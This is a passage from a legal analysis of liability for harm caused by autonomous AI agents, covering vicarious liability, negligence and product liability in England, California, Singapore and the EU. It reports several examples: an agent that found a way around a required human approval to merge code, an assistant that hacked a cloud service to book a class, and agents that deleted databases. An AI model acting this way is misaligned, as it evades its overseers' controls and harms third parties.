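The operator in the matplotlib dispute would be a borderline case. They told the program to blog about its work, which is some evidence that they authorised its posts. But they ran it as an experiment rather than a business, and said they had not read the attack before the program published it. The bot in the running case does not raise this issue, because it made no statement to the company whose database it deleted.

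### Vicarious liability for harm

If a human employee had deleted the database by accident, the company would probably sue the employer under vicarious liability. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer took every reasonable precaution. Common justifications are that the employer profits from the work, chooses and supervises the workers, and can insure against their mistakes. The rule does not usually cover independent contractors, who decide for themselves how to do the job.

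Under the Restatement, employees act within the scope of employment when they do assigned work or something else subject to the employer's control. They act outside it when they pursue an independent course of conduct that is not meant to serve the employer at all. Disobedience alone does not put an employee outside the scope of employment, so a delivery driver who speeds against orders while making deliveries is still within it. In *Joel v. Morison* (1834), an English judge said that a master is liable for a servant who makes a detour while on the master's business, but not for one who goes "on a frolic of his own".

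English courts now ask whether the wrong was closely connected with what the employee had authority to do. In 2014, an auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. His job gave him access to the data, but the UK Supreme Court held in 2020 that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta against the company.

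The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concludes that vicarious liability cannot apply directly to an AI system. Vicarious liability requires a wrong by another person, and an AI system cannot commit one because it is not a person and owes no one a duty. An employer may still be vicariously liable if a human employee uses AI carelessly. Where there is no contract, the taskforce expects most other claims to be for negligence.

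It does recognise one other way to hold an organisation liable without showing that it was careless. Some duties are non-delegable, so whoever owes them remains responsible no matter who does the work. Examples are a hospital's duty to treat patients safely and an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work. Mishcon de Reya reports that, under the final statement, the organisation is likely to be liable if an AI system causes the harm it had a duty to prevent, even if using the system was reasonable. These duties usually depend on an existing relationship, such as between hospital and patient, but the company in the running case had never heard of the bot.

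### The case for applying it by analogy

Some scholars would extend these rules to software. Samir Chopra and Laurence White, in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), argue that the law could treat a program as a kind of legal agent, which would make its operator answerable as a principal. Kolt notes that, under their approach, the case for using agency law becomes stronger as programs become more autonomous. Because programs have no intentions, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), would judge a program's behaviour by an objective standard, such as what the law expects of a reasonable person, and hold the people and companies who use it responsible. In their view, a company should not be able to lower the standard of care it owes by replacing a human with a program.

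*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes how Roman law held masters liable for the dealings of their slaves, who had no legal personality but often ran businesses for them. A master who had ordered a transaction was fully liable for it. If the slave had instead been managing a fund that the master had set aside, called a *peculium*, the master was liable only up to the value of the fund. The law can therefore make someone liable for an agent's dealings without treating the agent as a person. A modern equivalent might limit an operator's liability to the money in a program's account, but a victim who had lost $400,000 would then recover nothing from the operator if the account were empty.

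The disagreement matters most when no human was careless. Suppose the company in version B tested the bot thoroughly, restricted its access and monitored it, and the bot deleted the database anyway. If a human employee had carelessly done the same thing at work, the company would have to pay. On the taskforce's view, the company owes nothing under this rule if a program did it. Schneier asks why anyone would employ people if AI systems were cheaper and also let companies avoid liability. This is a strong argument, because the usual justifications for vicarious liability apply just as well when the worker is a program. The employer still profits from the work and can still insure against mistakes.

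But a court that accepted the analogy would have to decide what counts as carelessness in a program. It could ask whether a reasonable human would have sent the same command, but programs make mistakes that no human would make and avoid many that humans do. The court would also have to decide when a program acts outside the scope of its work. The bot has no private motives like the Morrisons auditor's grudge. If only a private purpose takes an act outside the scope of employment, almost everything a program does would fall within it, and operators would be liable for more than employers are. If the test is instead whether the act was part of the assigned task, a bizarre deletion might fall outside it, and the victim would get nothing in the kind of case that prompted the analogy.

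Some opponents, including the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, whom Kolt also quotes, think agency law would needlessly complicate the legal response to unexpected behaviour. Desai and Riedl also call it a mistake to extend the rules for human agents to software, though they think developers could learn from those rules when designing programs. For now, the taskforce probably describes English law correctly, and the analogy is better understood as a proposal to change it. English judges have extended vicarious liability to relationships that resemble employment, but those cases always involved a human wrongdoer.

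### When the supplier is the legal agent

*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, can seem to support the scholars who favour the analogy. Derek Mobley says that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and that they rejected him every time. He alleges that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday was not his prospective employer, but federal employment discrimination statutes also cover an employer's agents. In July 2024, the judge allowed him to proceed on the theory that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional task of rejecting some applicants and advancing others.

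Blycha and colleagues describe the claim as treating the vendor, Workday, as the employer's agent, which is more accurate than Frankfurt Kurnit's summary that the court regarded Workday's AI tools as the possible agent. As a company, Workday can agree to work for an employer, accept instructions and pay damages, so the case does not require treating software as a person. The ruling did not establish that Workday had discriminated, because it came at an early stage, when the judge had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true.

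The case is still useful to claimants because it adds a defendant with money. A supplier may be liable as a legal agent if it takes over a decision that its customer would otherwise make. A company that only sold the customer a spreadsheet would be much less likely to be liable. It is uncertain how far this reasoning extends beyond employment, because the argument depended on the wording of the discrimination statutes.

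Regulators have also resisted the idea that a company can avoid responsibility by blaming its software. In 2026, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission refused to treat software agents as independent actors. The chairman's position does not bind courts and would not give the company in the running case a right to damages. But the FTC decides which companies to investigate for unfair or deceptive practices, and a company that blamed its software would be unlikely to persuade it.

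### Applying the rules to the bot

In version A, the hobbyist is not a principal, because the bot is not a legal agent. The people who proposed and approved the fatal change were not the hobbyist's legal agents either, because they never agreed to act for the hobbyist, who had no control over them. They were also not employees, so ordinary vicarious liability does not apply. Apparent authority and the chatbot cases do not apply either, because the bot made no contract with the company and gave it no information.

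The instrument rule is the best option. The hobbyist started the bot, ran it on their own server and let it merge whatever the voters approved, so a court could fairly treat the command that deleted the database as coming from the hobbyist's tool. That would not be enough for the company to win. A contract made through a tool binds its user without proof of fault, but people are not automatically liable for accidents that happen while they are using one. A homeowner whose lawnmower throws a stone through a neighbour's window, for example, is generally liable only if they were careless. The company would need to show that the hobbyist was at fault, or find a ground of liability that does not require fault.

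Version B gives the lawyers more grounds for a claim. The business cannot avoid liability by describing the bot as a separate entity, and it acts through human employees. One of them may have given the bot access it did not need, ignored a warning or approved automatic merging without a test. If that employee was careless while doing their job, the business is vicariously liable in the ordinary way, and the claim does not depend on comparing software to an employee. The lawyers would therefore ask for records showing who set the bot's permissions and who was supposed to be watching it on the night of the deletion.

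If the business had hired another firm to run the bot, the company's claim against the business would be weaker. The firm would probably be an independent contractor, and the business would not usually be liable for the firm's carelessness, although the company could sue the firm directly. If the records showed that everyone involved had done their job properly, the company would have to persuade a court to accept the analogy between the bot and a human employee.

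## Negligence in building, releasing or supervising the program

If the bot is only a tool, the company still has to show that someone handled it carelessly, which is a claim in negligence. The company must prove all five parts of the claim: the defendant owed the company a duty to take care, the defendant breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would have, the breach caused the loss, a loss of that kind was foreseeable, and the loss is the sort of damage the law compensates. A program cannot be careless in the legal sense, so each part concerns a person or company that wrote the program, released it or had the job of watching it.

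### Who owes a duty to a stranger

California's civil code by default makes people responsible for injuries that result from their "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). That property seems to include a hobbyist's server and the bot running on it.

English judges look for a closer relationship. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held that a drinks manufacturer could owe a duty to a woman who said she fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a snail in it. She had no contract with anyone because a friend had bought the bottle, but the manufacturer should have had its eventual consumers in mind. The company in the running case has no contract either, and it was not a consumer of the bot. It would have to argue that anyone who connects a self-changing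 program to the internet should have in mind the people whose machines the program can reach.

The duty gets weaker further up the supply chain. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, which summarises the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 statement, gives the example of a tool that helps radiologists read scans. Its developer may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to notice. The developer of a general-purpose model probably owes no duty for harm from uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested, because such a model has so many uses. A claim against the company that trained the bot's model is therefore much weaker than one against the hobbyist.

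The taskforce also thinks that developers who release updates to fix known risks are more likely to have taken on a duty. A&O Shearman finds this surprising, since it seems to penalise developers for trying to prevent harm. But a developer that stopped updating would take a greater risk, because a court might find a duty anyway and treat the missing update as a breach. The same reasoning could apply to an operator like ChaosBot's, who kept repairing and restarting the program.

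*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, reports more doubt about liability to strangers. It draws on the views of more than 20 people from law firms, universities, government and technology companies. Singapore's courts require "proximity", a sufficiently close and direct relationship between the parties. The group noted that a company might be best placed to stop its program from harming outsiders and still not be close enough to them to owe them a duty, since otherwise it would owe a duty to everyone. Some members replied that control itself creates proximity. This seems right for the hobbyist, who decided where the bot ran and what it could connect to, but it is less convincing for a contributor who proposed one change and never returned.

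### How much care is enough

Negligence is judged against what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have done. IMDA's paper applies this standard to a hypothetical case. Alice asks a personal assistant program to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The cloud service that stores her details is down for maintenance, so the program hacks into it to get them. The service suffers more downtime, and other customers' files become public.

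The group asked what each party controlled. The model's developer could train the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and could warn other companies where that training was unreliable. The company that built the assistant could test for the same problems and require human approval. Alice could tell the program to ask before doing anything drastic, and she did. Watching it constantly would have defeated the purpose of having an assistant, and the group doubted that the law should expect that of a "reasonable non-technical user". The hobbyist in version A is in a worse position than Alice, because a court would probably hold someone who lets strangers rewrite a program to the standard of a competent programmer.

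The precaution also has to work. A member of the Singapore group described a real program that had fixed a bug and needed approval to merge the fix from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The program found a way around the requirement. After incidents like this, an operator who only told a program not to merge its own changes will find it harder to claim they were careful than one who withheld the permission needed to merge them.

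Human review of every action is rarely practical. The group suggested that operators could let routine, low-risk actions through and require human approval for significant ones. Erik already does roughly this. His coding program merges its own documentation but not changes to its operating instructions.

### The Hand formula

American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank with its cargo, while the employee who should have been aboard had been away for 21 hours. To decide whether the barge's owner was at fault, Judge Learned Hand compared three quantities: the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). Failing to take the precaution is careless if

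B < P × L

Suppose the hobbyist in version A could have paid someone $5,000 a year to review every merge, and that without review the bot had a 2% chance each year of destroying $400,000 worth of data. The expected loss was 0.02 × $400,000, or $8,000 a year. Review would have cost less, so the hobbyist was careless not to arrange it.

The answer changes if the probability was 1%. The expected loss is then $4,000, and a reasonable person would not spend $5,000 to avoid it. The two sides of the formula are equal at 1.25%, so the case could depend on whether an expert puts the risk slightly above or below that figure.

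The calculation also assumes that review would catch every dangerous change. If it caught only half, it would prevent $4,000 of expected loss and would not be worth $5,000 even at the 2% estimate. The victim's case would be stronger if the bot posed the same risk to ten companies, because the expected loss would be $80,000 while the cost of review would stay the same. The company's lawyers could also propose a cheaper precaution, such as blocking the bot from sending commands to other people's machines, which might take an afternoon. If that cost $500 and worked, it would be worth doing at any probability of harm above 0.125%.

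Probably no one has a good estimate of P. Even if 100 similar bots had run for a year without destroying any data, that record would be statistically compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 3%, well above the break-even point. It would also describe older versions of the code, since the bot rewrites itself. In a lawsuit, this uncertainty hurts the company first, because as the claimant it has to prove carelessness.

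Courts seldom do this arithmetic. Hand conceded in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) that only the burden of care could ever be estimated in numbers, and often not even that. The formula is more useful for identifying what the parties disagree about. A&O Shearman expects English courts to rely on industry guidance, expert evidence, and how the defendant chose and tested the model. The taskforce considers professionals who use AI likely to be negligent if they fail to oversee its outputs. After a first bad incident, P is clearly higher than the operator had assumed, so the fact that MJ Rathbun ran for six more days after the attack on Shambaugh would count against its operator.

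### Whether more care would have prevented it

The company must next show that the loss would not have happened but for the breach. If a reviewer would have approved the destructive change anyway, perhaps because the dangerous command was hidden among thousands of lines of harmless code, the failure to review it did not cause the deletion. The hobbyist would then win on this point despite having been careless.

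Autonomy makes the comparison harder because a court must work out what the program would have done under different conditions. In Alice's case, the program wrote that it should ask her about the hack, but that it would go ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up. This suggests that better instructions would not have helped, so a claim that Alice had worded hers carelessly would probably fail on causation. But such text is not always an accurate account of how a model reached its decision, and IMDA's group did not settle how much weight a court should give it.

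English law has some ways to fill these gaps. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce suggests that experts could run simulations with different inputs or safeguards. This method suits a bot like the one in the running case, because its code history should contain the exact version that ran that night. If the bot uses a language model, the experts would need to run it many times, because the same input can produce different actions. If the defendant failed to keep records, a court may draw inferences against them or treat the claimant's evidence more generously.

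The but-for test also works badly when several people are at fault. Suppose a change needed ten votes and received fifteen. Each voter could truthfully say that the bot would have merged it without their vote. Mishcon de Reya describes an alternative in the taskforce's final statement. Under this approach, it may be enough that a defendant's breach "materially contributed to the damage", even if it was neither necessary nor sufficient on its own. Courts already use this approach in some industrial disease and medical cases. But it applies only to people who breached a duty, and it is doubtful whether someone who clicked a thumbs-up symbol owed one.

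The House of Lords made a more generous exception in *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), where workers had developed cancer after several employers exposed them to asbestos. Scientists could not show which exposure had caused the disease, so the court accepted it as enough that each employer had materially increased the risk. English courts have not extended this exception beyond personal injury, and a company suing over a lost database would be asking them to go considerably further.

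### The kind of harm and the exact route

A defendant is liable only for harm of a kind that a reasonable person would have foreseen. This rule usually protects operators of unpredictable programs less than they might expect.

The Law Commission imagines a household robot that cleans without supervision. Its makers followed every applicable standard, designed it to recognise people and avoid hurting them, and found no injuries in a very large number of tests. One robot then injures an infant while cleaning, and no one can find out why. It may have mistaken the infant for rubbish, or calculated that the home would stay cleaner if the infant could not make a mess.

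The claimant has to show that this kind of harm was foreseeable, but not that anyone could have predicted how the accident would happen. It is enough that a machine moving around the same rooms as an infant might injure the infant somehow, and even a very small risk can be foreseeable in law. This would answer the makers' argument that no one could have foreseen the accident. If the law required people to foresee exactly how an accident would happen, careless defendants would often escape liability, because most accidents are strange in their details. Requiring them to foresee the kind of harm still limits liability to the risks that made their conduct careless.

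The makers may still avoid liability by showing that they did not breach their duty of care. If they took every reasonable precaution against injuring people, there was no breach, however foreseeable the injury was.

Deciding what counts as a "kind" of harm is difficult. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held that burns were foreseeable from a paraffin lamp, so his claim succeeded even though no one could have expected the explosion. A year later, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, a lid slipped into a vat of molten chemicals, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a worker. The Court of Appeal accepted that a splash was foreseeable but treated the eruption as a different danger, and the worker lost. A judge could probably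 have treated the explosion in *Hughes* as a different danger too, or the eruption in *Doughty* as another way of being burned by the chemicals.

Singapore's group faced the same problem. Its paper gives the example of a company whose trading program steals from other users' accounts. The company may not have foreseen theft, but it would have foreseen that the program could cause financial loss, if only by trading badly. If the harm is described as financial loss, the company could be liable. The paper treats Alice's program as a harder case, since hacking a cloud service was arguably an "abnormal and disproportionate escalation" of booking a class.

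Some members of the group went further and treated unpredictability itself as a foreseen risk. That argument is too broad, because if "something may go wrong" counted as a kind of harm, the foreseeability test would exclude nothing. The hobbyist can lose on a narrower argument, since damage to other people's data is an obvious risk of a connected program that runs strangers' code. That risk is also better known now than when ChaosBot appeared in 2017. Courts judge foreseeability by what people could have known at the time, so the deletions at Replit and PocketOS make it harder for later defendants to argue that they could not have foreseen such damage.

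### Whether lost data counts as damage

The company may struggle to recover its $400,000 because negligence law protects people's bodies and physical property much more readily than their finances. This is an old problem that has little to do with autonomy. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), contractors carelessly cut the power to an English factory. The factory recovered the value of the metal spoiled in its furnace and the profit it would have made on that metal, but nothing for the other batches it could not melt while the power was off, because that loss was purely economic. In 2019, California's Supreme Court similarly refused to compensate businesses that had lost income, but suffered no property damage, after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles.

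A deleted database is hard to classify under this distinction because the company still has a working server. American courts have disagreed about lost data, mostly in disputes over insurance policies that cover physical damage. A federal court in Arizona held in 2000 that physical damage could include the loss of programming and data, but a federal appeals court held in 2003 that data and software were not tangible property. In England, the Court of Appeal decided in *Your Response v Datateam* (2014) that a person could not physically possess a database, though that case concerned an unpaid bill rather than negligence.

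The company's best argument would be that the bot altered its server, which is certainly property, and that the rest of the loss followed from that. If that argument failed, the company would have to persuade the court to recognise a duty to prevent purely economic loss, which courts rarely do between strangers. Singapore might be a better place to sue in this respect, since its courts use a single test of duty for every type of loss.

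### Autonomous acts and misuse by others

The taskforce's statement is the fullest attempt so far to explain how an English court would combine these elements. The taskforce's chair, Sir Geoffrey Vos, is one of the most senior judges in England. In the *John Lehane Memorial Lecture*, Vos (2026) said it might seem obvious to lawyers that ordinary negligence principles apply to AI, but that many other people were uncertain. The statement does not bind courts, and there are few cases to test it against.

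Its strongest claim is that a developer or operator is "highly likely" to be liable for harm an AI system causes by acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, this means developers are more likely to be liable the more their systems can do without human input.

Under the statement, however, a developer or operator is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the system was obviously dangerous or they could and should have prevented the misuse. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains the comparison with a knife manufacturer, which knows that some customers may commit crimes but is not generally liable when one does. The criminal's independent decision breaks the chain of causation between the manufacturer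 and the injury.

A defendant might argue that a program's autonomous act breaks the chain of causation because it resembles an independent human decision. When a criminal's decision breaks the chain, the victim can still sue the criminal. If a program's decision had the same effect, the victim might have no one to sue, which is a good policy reason for not letting operators rely on this argument.

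The sentence containing "highly likely" is about causation, so it probably assumes that the claimant has already proved a duty and a breach, and it does not guarantee compensation. Elsewhere, the taskforce says that without fault "the risk of harm lies where it falls", which means that the victim bears it. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce also accepts that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless the law develops. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker, who was a member of the expert group that supported the drafting, lists highly autonomous systems among the most difficult challenges that remain.

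In the running case, the deletion was an autonomous act if the bot's model came up with the command, and misuse if a contributor hid the command in the change in order to destroy the database. Comparing the hobbyist to the knife manufacturer would be a poor defence to misuse, because the hobbyist invited strangers to rewrite a running program and could have checked what they sent. If the contributor made a mistake, there was no bad actor, and faulty code is exactly what a reviewer would look for.

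The paper from Singapore's IMDA starts from a similar position. Most of the group thought that contract and negligence could deal with many cases, perhaps with some adaptation. But the paper is much less confident about the outcome. It makes no prediction like "highly likely", stresses how expensive it would be for a consumer or a stranger to prove what went wrong, and leaves open who should bear a loss that no one could have foreseen. The difference is partly one of purpose. The taskforce exists to promote English law to businesses, which gives it a reason to emphasise certainty, while IMDA's paper was meant to identify problems for further study.

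### California's ban on blaming the program

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Assembly Bill 316 added this rule to the California Civil Code as section 1714.46, which has been in force since January 1, 2026.

The change is modest. Claimants must still prove every element of their case, and the Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had used the argument successfully. The committee's example of a failed attempt was Air Canada's, before a Canadian tribunal. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared that courts would read it as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The California Senate Rules Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025)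 describes an amendment of September 2, 2025, that clarified which defences and evidence remained available.

The final text lets a defendant present any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence that someone else was at fault. The hobbyist therefore may not argue that they are not responsible because the bot acted on its own, but they may argue that no reasonable person could have foreseen what it did, and support this with the same evidence about the bot's behaviour. Defendants can still use autonomy to show that an element of negligence is missing, which was always the more promising argument.

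The words "developed, modified, or used" are broad and would probably cover a contributor whose code became part of the bot, though being covered only removes a defence and does not create a duty. The definition of artificial intelligence may be a bigger obstacle, because it requires a system that can "infer" from its input how to generate outputs. A bot that only counts votes and merges the winner follows fixed rules, so it might fall outside the statute even if no human controls what it becomes.

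### When everyone was careful

The main objection to relying on negligence is that reasonable care cannot remove all the risk from these programs. IMDA's group accepted that the hack in Alice's case might have happened even if everyone had acted reasonably, because existing safeguards have limits. The cloud service and its customers would then bear the loss, although they gained nothing from the program and had no say in how it worked.

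The Law Commission points out that a gap in liability is not always a defect. A careful human who accidentally deleted someone's database would owe nothing, so it would be odd to guarantee compensation when a program does the same. But a careful human usually makes such mistakes one at a time. A company can run thousands of copies of a program, keep the savings and leave strangers to bear the losses from the small share of accidents that no reasonable precaution would have prevented.

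A second reply is that choosing to run an unpredictable program can itself be careless. Some of the Singapore group pointed out that the degree of autonomy is a design choice. If no one can make a program safe while it has access to other people's systems, a reasonable person might not give it that access. Under the Hand formula, the burden of that precaution is what the operator would lose by running a more limited program. The hobbyist would lose very little, since the bot had no set purpose, but the loss could be enormous for a hospital whose program finds tumours that doctors miss.

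This reply works well in version A but may not help the victim in version B if the company took every reasonable precaution with a bot that did useful work. A court could then find a breach only by demanding more than reasonable care, which would amount to strict liability. Some members of IMDA's group would prefer to impose strict liability openly, at least for high-risk uses, while others feared that it would treat careful companies no better than careless ones. Under current negligence law, the database's owner would have to bear the $400,000 loss.

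## Product liability and the difference from ordinary software

Product liability may help a victim when everyone involved was careful, because the maker of a defective product can owe compensation without having been careless. American courts developed this rule in the 1960s for goods such as power tools and cars. They reasoned that manufacturers are better able than customers to prevent accidents, and can spread the cost of those that still happen through their prices. Makers of ordinary software have seldom had to pay under this rule, but some of the reasons for that do not apply when a program harms a stranger.

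### Why software makers have seldom paid

Most people harmed by a software fault have accepted a licence that limits what they can claim. M.A. Mortenson, a construction company, used a program from Timberline Software to prepare a bid, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. In 2000 the Washington Supreme Court enforced a licence term that limited Timberline's liability to what Mortenson had paid for the software.

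A customer can rarely avoid the licence terms by suing in tort. Under the economic loss rule, a buyer must rely on the contract if a product's failure causes only financial loss or damages only the product itself. The US Supreme Court adopted this rule for maritime cases in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), after turbines failed on several ships, and most states have a version of it. For software customers, that contract usually disclaims liability. The rule has exceptions. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, and Delta Air Lines sued over losses it estimated at $500 million. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta proceed with claims for gross negligence and computer trespass.

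It is also uncertain whether software is a "product" at all. The Restatement (Third) of Torts defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption", plus other things distributed and used in a similar way. Ideas and information generally do not count. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide could not sue its publisher in product liability. The judges suggested that software that fails to do its job might be different. Software inside a physical object causes less difficulty, because the object is clearly a product. In 2013 an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million against Toyota over a fatal crash after hearing expert evidence about faults in the car's software.

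Free software usually comes with an even broader disclaimer. The MIT licence, one of the most widely used open-source licences, lets anyone with a copy of the code use, change and share it. It provides the software "as is" and excludes the authors' liability for any claim, "whether in an action of contract, tort or otherwise".

Suppose the bot in the running case carries an MIT licence, which disclaims its developers' liability. The hobbyist received the code on those terms, so if the bot had wiped the hobbyist's own disk, they would have little hope of recovering anything from the developers. The company with the database never obtained a copy or agreed to the terms. Two people cannot sign away a third person's right to sue, so the licence does not affect the company's claim, however broadly it is worded. It may still affect who ends up paying, because if the hobbyist compensated the company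 and then tried to recover the money from the developers, they would be claiming as a user of the code, and the disclaimer could apply to them.

This distinction has seldom mattered, because ordinary software mostly harms the people who use it. A spreadsheet with a bug gives its own user the wrong total. A software agent that can log in to other people's machines is much more likely to harm someone who has never seen its licence.

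### What changes when a program changes itself

Product liability law developed around objects that were finished when they left the factory, so an American court asks whether the product was defective when it left the seller. The code that deleted the database did not exist when ChaosBot's author published the first version. Because the voting window lasted only two or three hours, ChaosBot could have become a different program several times in one day. Its author could truthfully have said that the version they released had never harmed anyone.

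The law also assumes that a person chooses each use. A database program is not defective just because it has a delete command, and if someone deletes the wrong file, the mistake is usually theirs. When a software agent sends the same command without a person's instruction, no user's mistake could explain the loss, so the court has to judge the choice as part of the product. This probably helps claimants. Manufacturers often argue that the victim misused the product, but the company in the running case did not use the bot.

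Another assumption is that the maker controls later changes. If Microsoft sends out a faulty Windows update, Microsoft wrote it and decided to release it. ChaosBot's creator left most of the writing and release decisions to contributors and voters. As a defendant, the creator would argue that they had no control over the changes, while a claimant would argue that they chose to accept changes from anyone.

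### Manufacturing defects, design defects and warnings

The Restatement recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a cracked weld on one bicycle in an otherwise sound batch. The maker is liable no matter how careful they were. Software rarely has such defects, because every copy is the same.

The fatal change would not easily count as a manufacturing defect either. The bot ran the code that voters had approved, so it matched its design at that moment. The company's lawyers could argue that no one designed the bot to delete strangers' data, but that reasoning would make every unwelcome output a manufacturing defect, which courts are unlikely to accept. The argument would be stronger if the merge itself had gone wrong, for example if the bot had installed a change that voters had rejected.

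A design defect affects every copy of a product. The claimant generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. This is difficult with an AI model. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that no one programs a particular output into a model, so it is hard to identify the design choice that produced it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a model makes the choices it does.

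The company's lawyers could avoid having to explain the model, however, by criticising the system around it, which merged changes straight into a live program with internet access. The system could have run each change in an isolated copy first, or had no way to send commands to other people's machines. This defect was present in the first version, so the author could not argue in defence that the harmful code came later.

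Under this test, a court weighs risks against the cost of avoiding them, as in negligence, so the test is less strict than the name "strict liability" suggests. But the burden of proof may differ. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that once a claimant shows that a product's design caused the injury, the maker can be liable unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Uncertainty about how often self-merging bots destroy data weakens a victim's negligence claim, but under *Barker* it could weaken the maker's defense.

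A product can also be defective because it lacks a reasonable warning. ChaosBot's README warned that the program might turn malicious, but a warning on the project's page could not have protected the company, which had never heard of the bot. The company's lawyers would have to argue that a clearer warning would have persuaded the hobbyist to restrict the bot's access. That is hard to believe, because the hobbyist had deliberately let strangers rewrite the program.

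Being a stranger would not prevent the company from suing. In *West v. Caterpillar Tractor* (1976), the Florida Supreme Court joined other states in extending strict liability to foreseeable bystanders, in that case a pedestrian hit by a reversing road grader. The bigger obstacle is finding a seller, because American product liability applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products. The hobbyist in version A sells nothing, and the business in version B uses the bot rather than supplying it to customers. The most promising defendant is therefore a company that commercially supplied the agent software or the AI model inside it, if there is one.

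### The European directive

The EU has answered several of these questions by legislation. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), Directive 2024/2853, replaces rules from 1985. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. The old rules still cover earlier products.

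A directive takes effect mainly through national legislation, which EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* says member states must have in place by the same date. The deadline matters because a victim cannot normally rely on a directive directly against a private company, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in *Faccini Dori* (1994). If a country missed the deadline, its judges would have to interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they could, and a victim who still lost might have a claim against the state. National rules should be similar once they are in place, because Article 3 generally forbids both stricter and weaker versions.

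Article 4 defines software as a product, whether it runs on a local device or in the cloud. Source code on its own counts as information, so a contributor who only posts code is unlikely to be a manufacturer. Someone who develops a product for their own use can be a manufacturer, which would include the business in version B if it built the bot. The business would not need to supply the bot to customers, because the bot's first commercial use in the EU could count as putting it into service.

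Under Article 7, a product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires or than the public at large is entitled to expect, a standard that bystanders can also rely on. Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to learn or acquire new features after sale. Under a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, a manufacturer who designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for harm from that behaviour. This comes close to ruling out autonomy as an excuse, although recitals only guide interpretation and the claimant must still show a defect. Under another recital, listing possible dangers does not make a defective product safe, so a README like ChaosBot's would have little value as a defence.

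Manufacturers can often avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from software, including updates, within the manufacturer's control. Control includes changes by third parties that the manufacturer authorises or consents to. A business that builds a bot to install whatever voters approve has arguably consented to every change in advance. Under one recital, merely making it technically possible to add someone else's component does not amount to consent, but this bot also installs the change and runs it. The recital would be more useful to an author whose code other people altered on their own machines.

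A product that is changed substantially enough counts as a new product. Unless product safety rules set their own threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. It must also create a new hazard, change an existing one or raise the level of risk. An update or an AI system's continuous learning can meet this test. A commercial bot from before December 2026 could therefore come under the new rules with its next major merge, and the ten-year limit on claims in Article 17 could restart with each such merge. But ChaosBot had no set purpose that a change could alter, and the maker of a similar bot might argue that it had foreseen every change because it expected that anything could happen.

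Article 9 lets a court require the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, such as logs, once the claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. If the defendant refuses, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. It is less clear what happens if the defendant deleted the logs before anyone asked for them.

The court must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in ordinary circumstances. A program that wipes the computer of someone who has never used the program might well qualify. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Defendants may rebut all these presumptions.

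A manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that even the most advanced knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect. Member states may remove this defence for particular types of product. The defence would be weak in the running case if the harmful command was in the bot's code history, where anyone could have read it before the merge.

Under Article 13, a third party's role in causing the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. If a contributor deliberately hid a destructive command in a change, the maker of a defective bot would still owe the victim full compensation. English negligence law is more generous to developers in cases of misuse. Article 15 also prevents manufacturers from limiting their liability to victims by contract, so the disclaimer in the MIT licence would fail even against someone who had accepted it.

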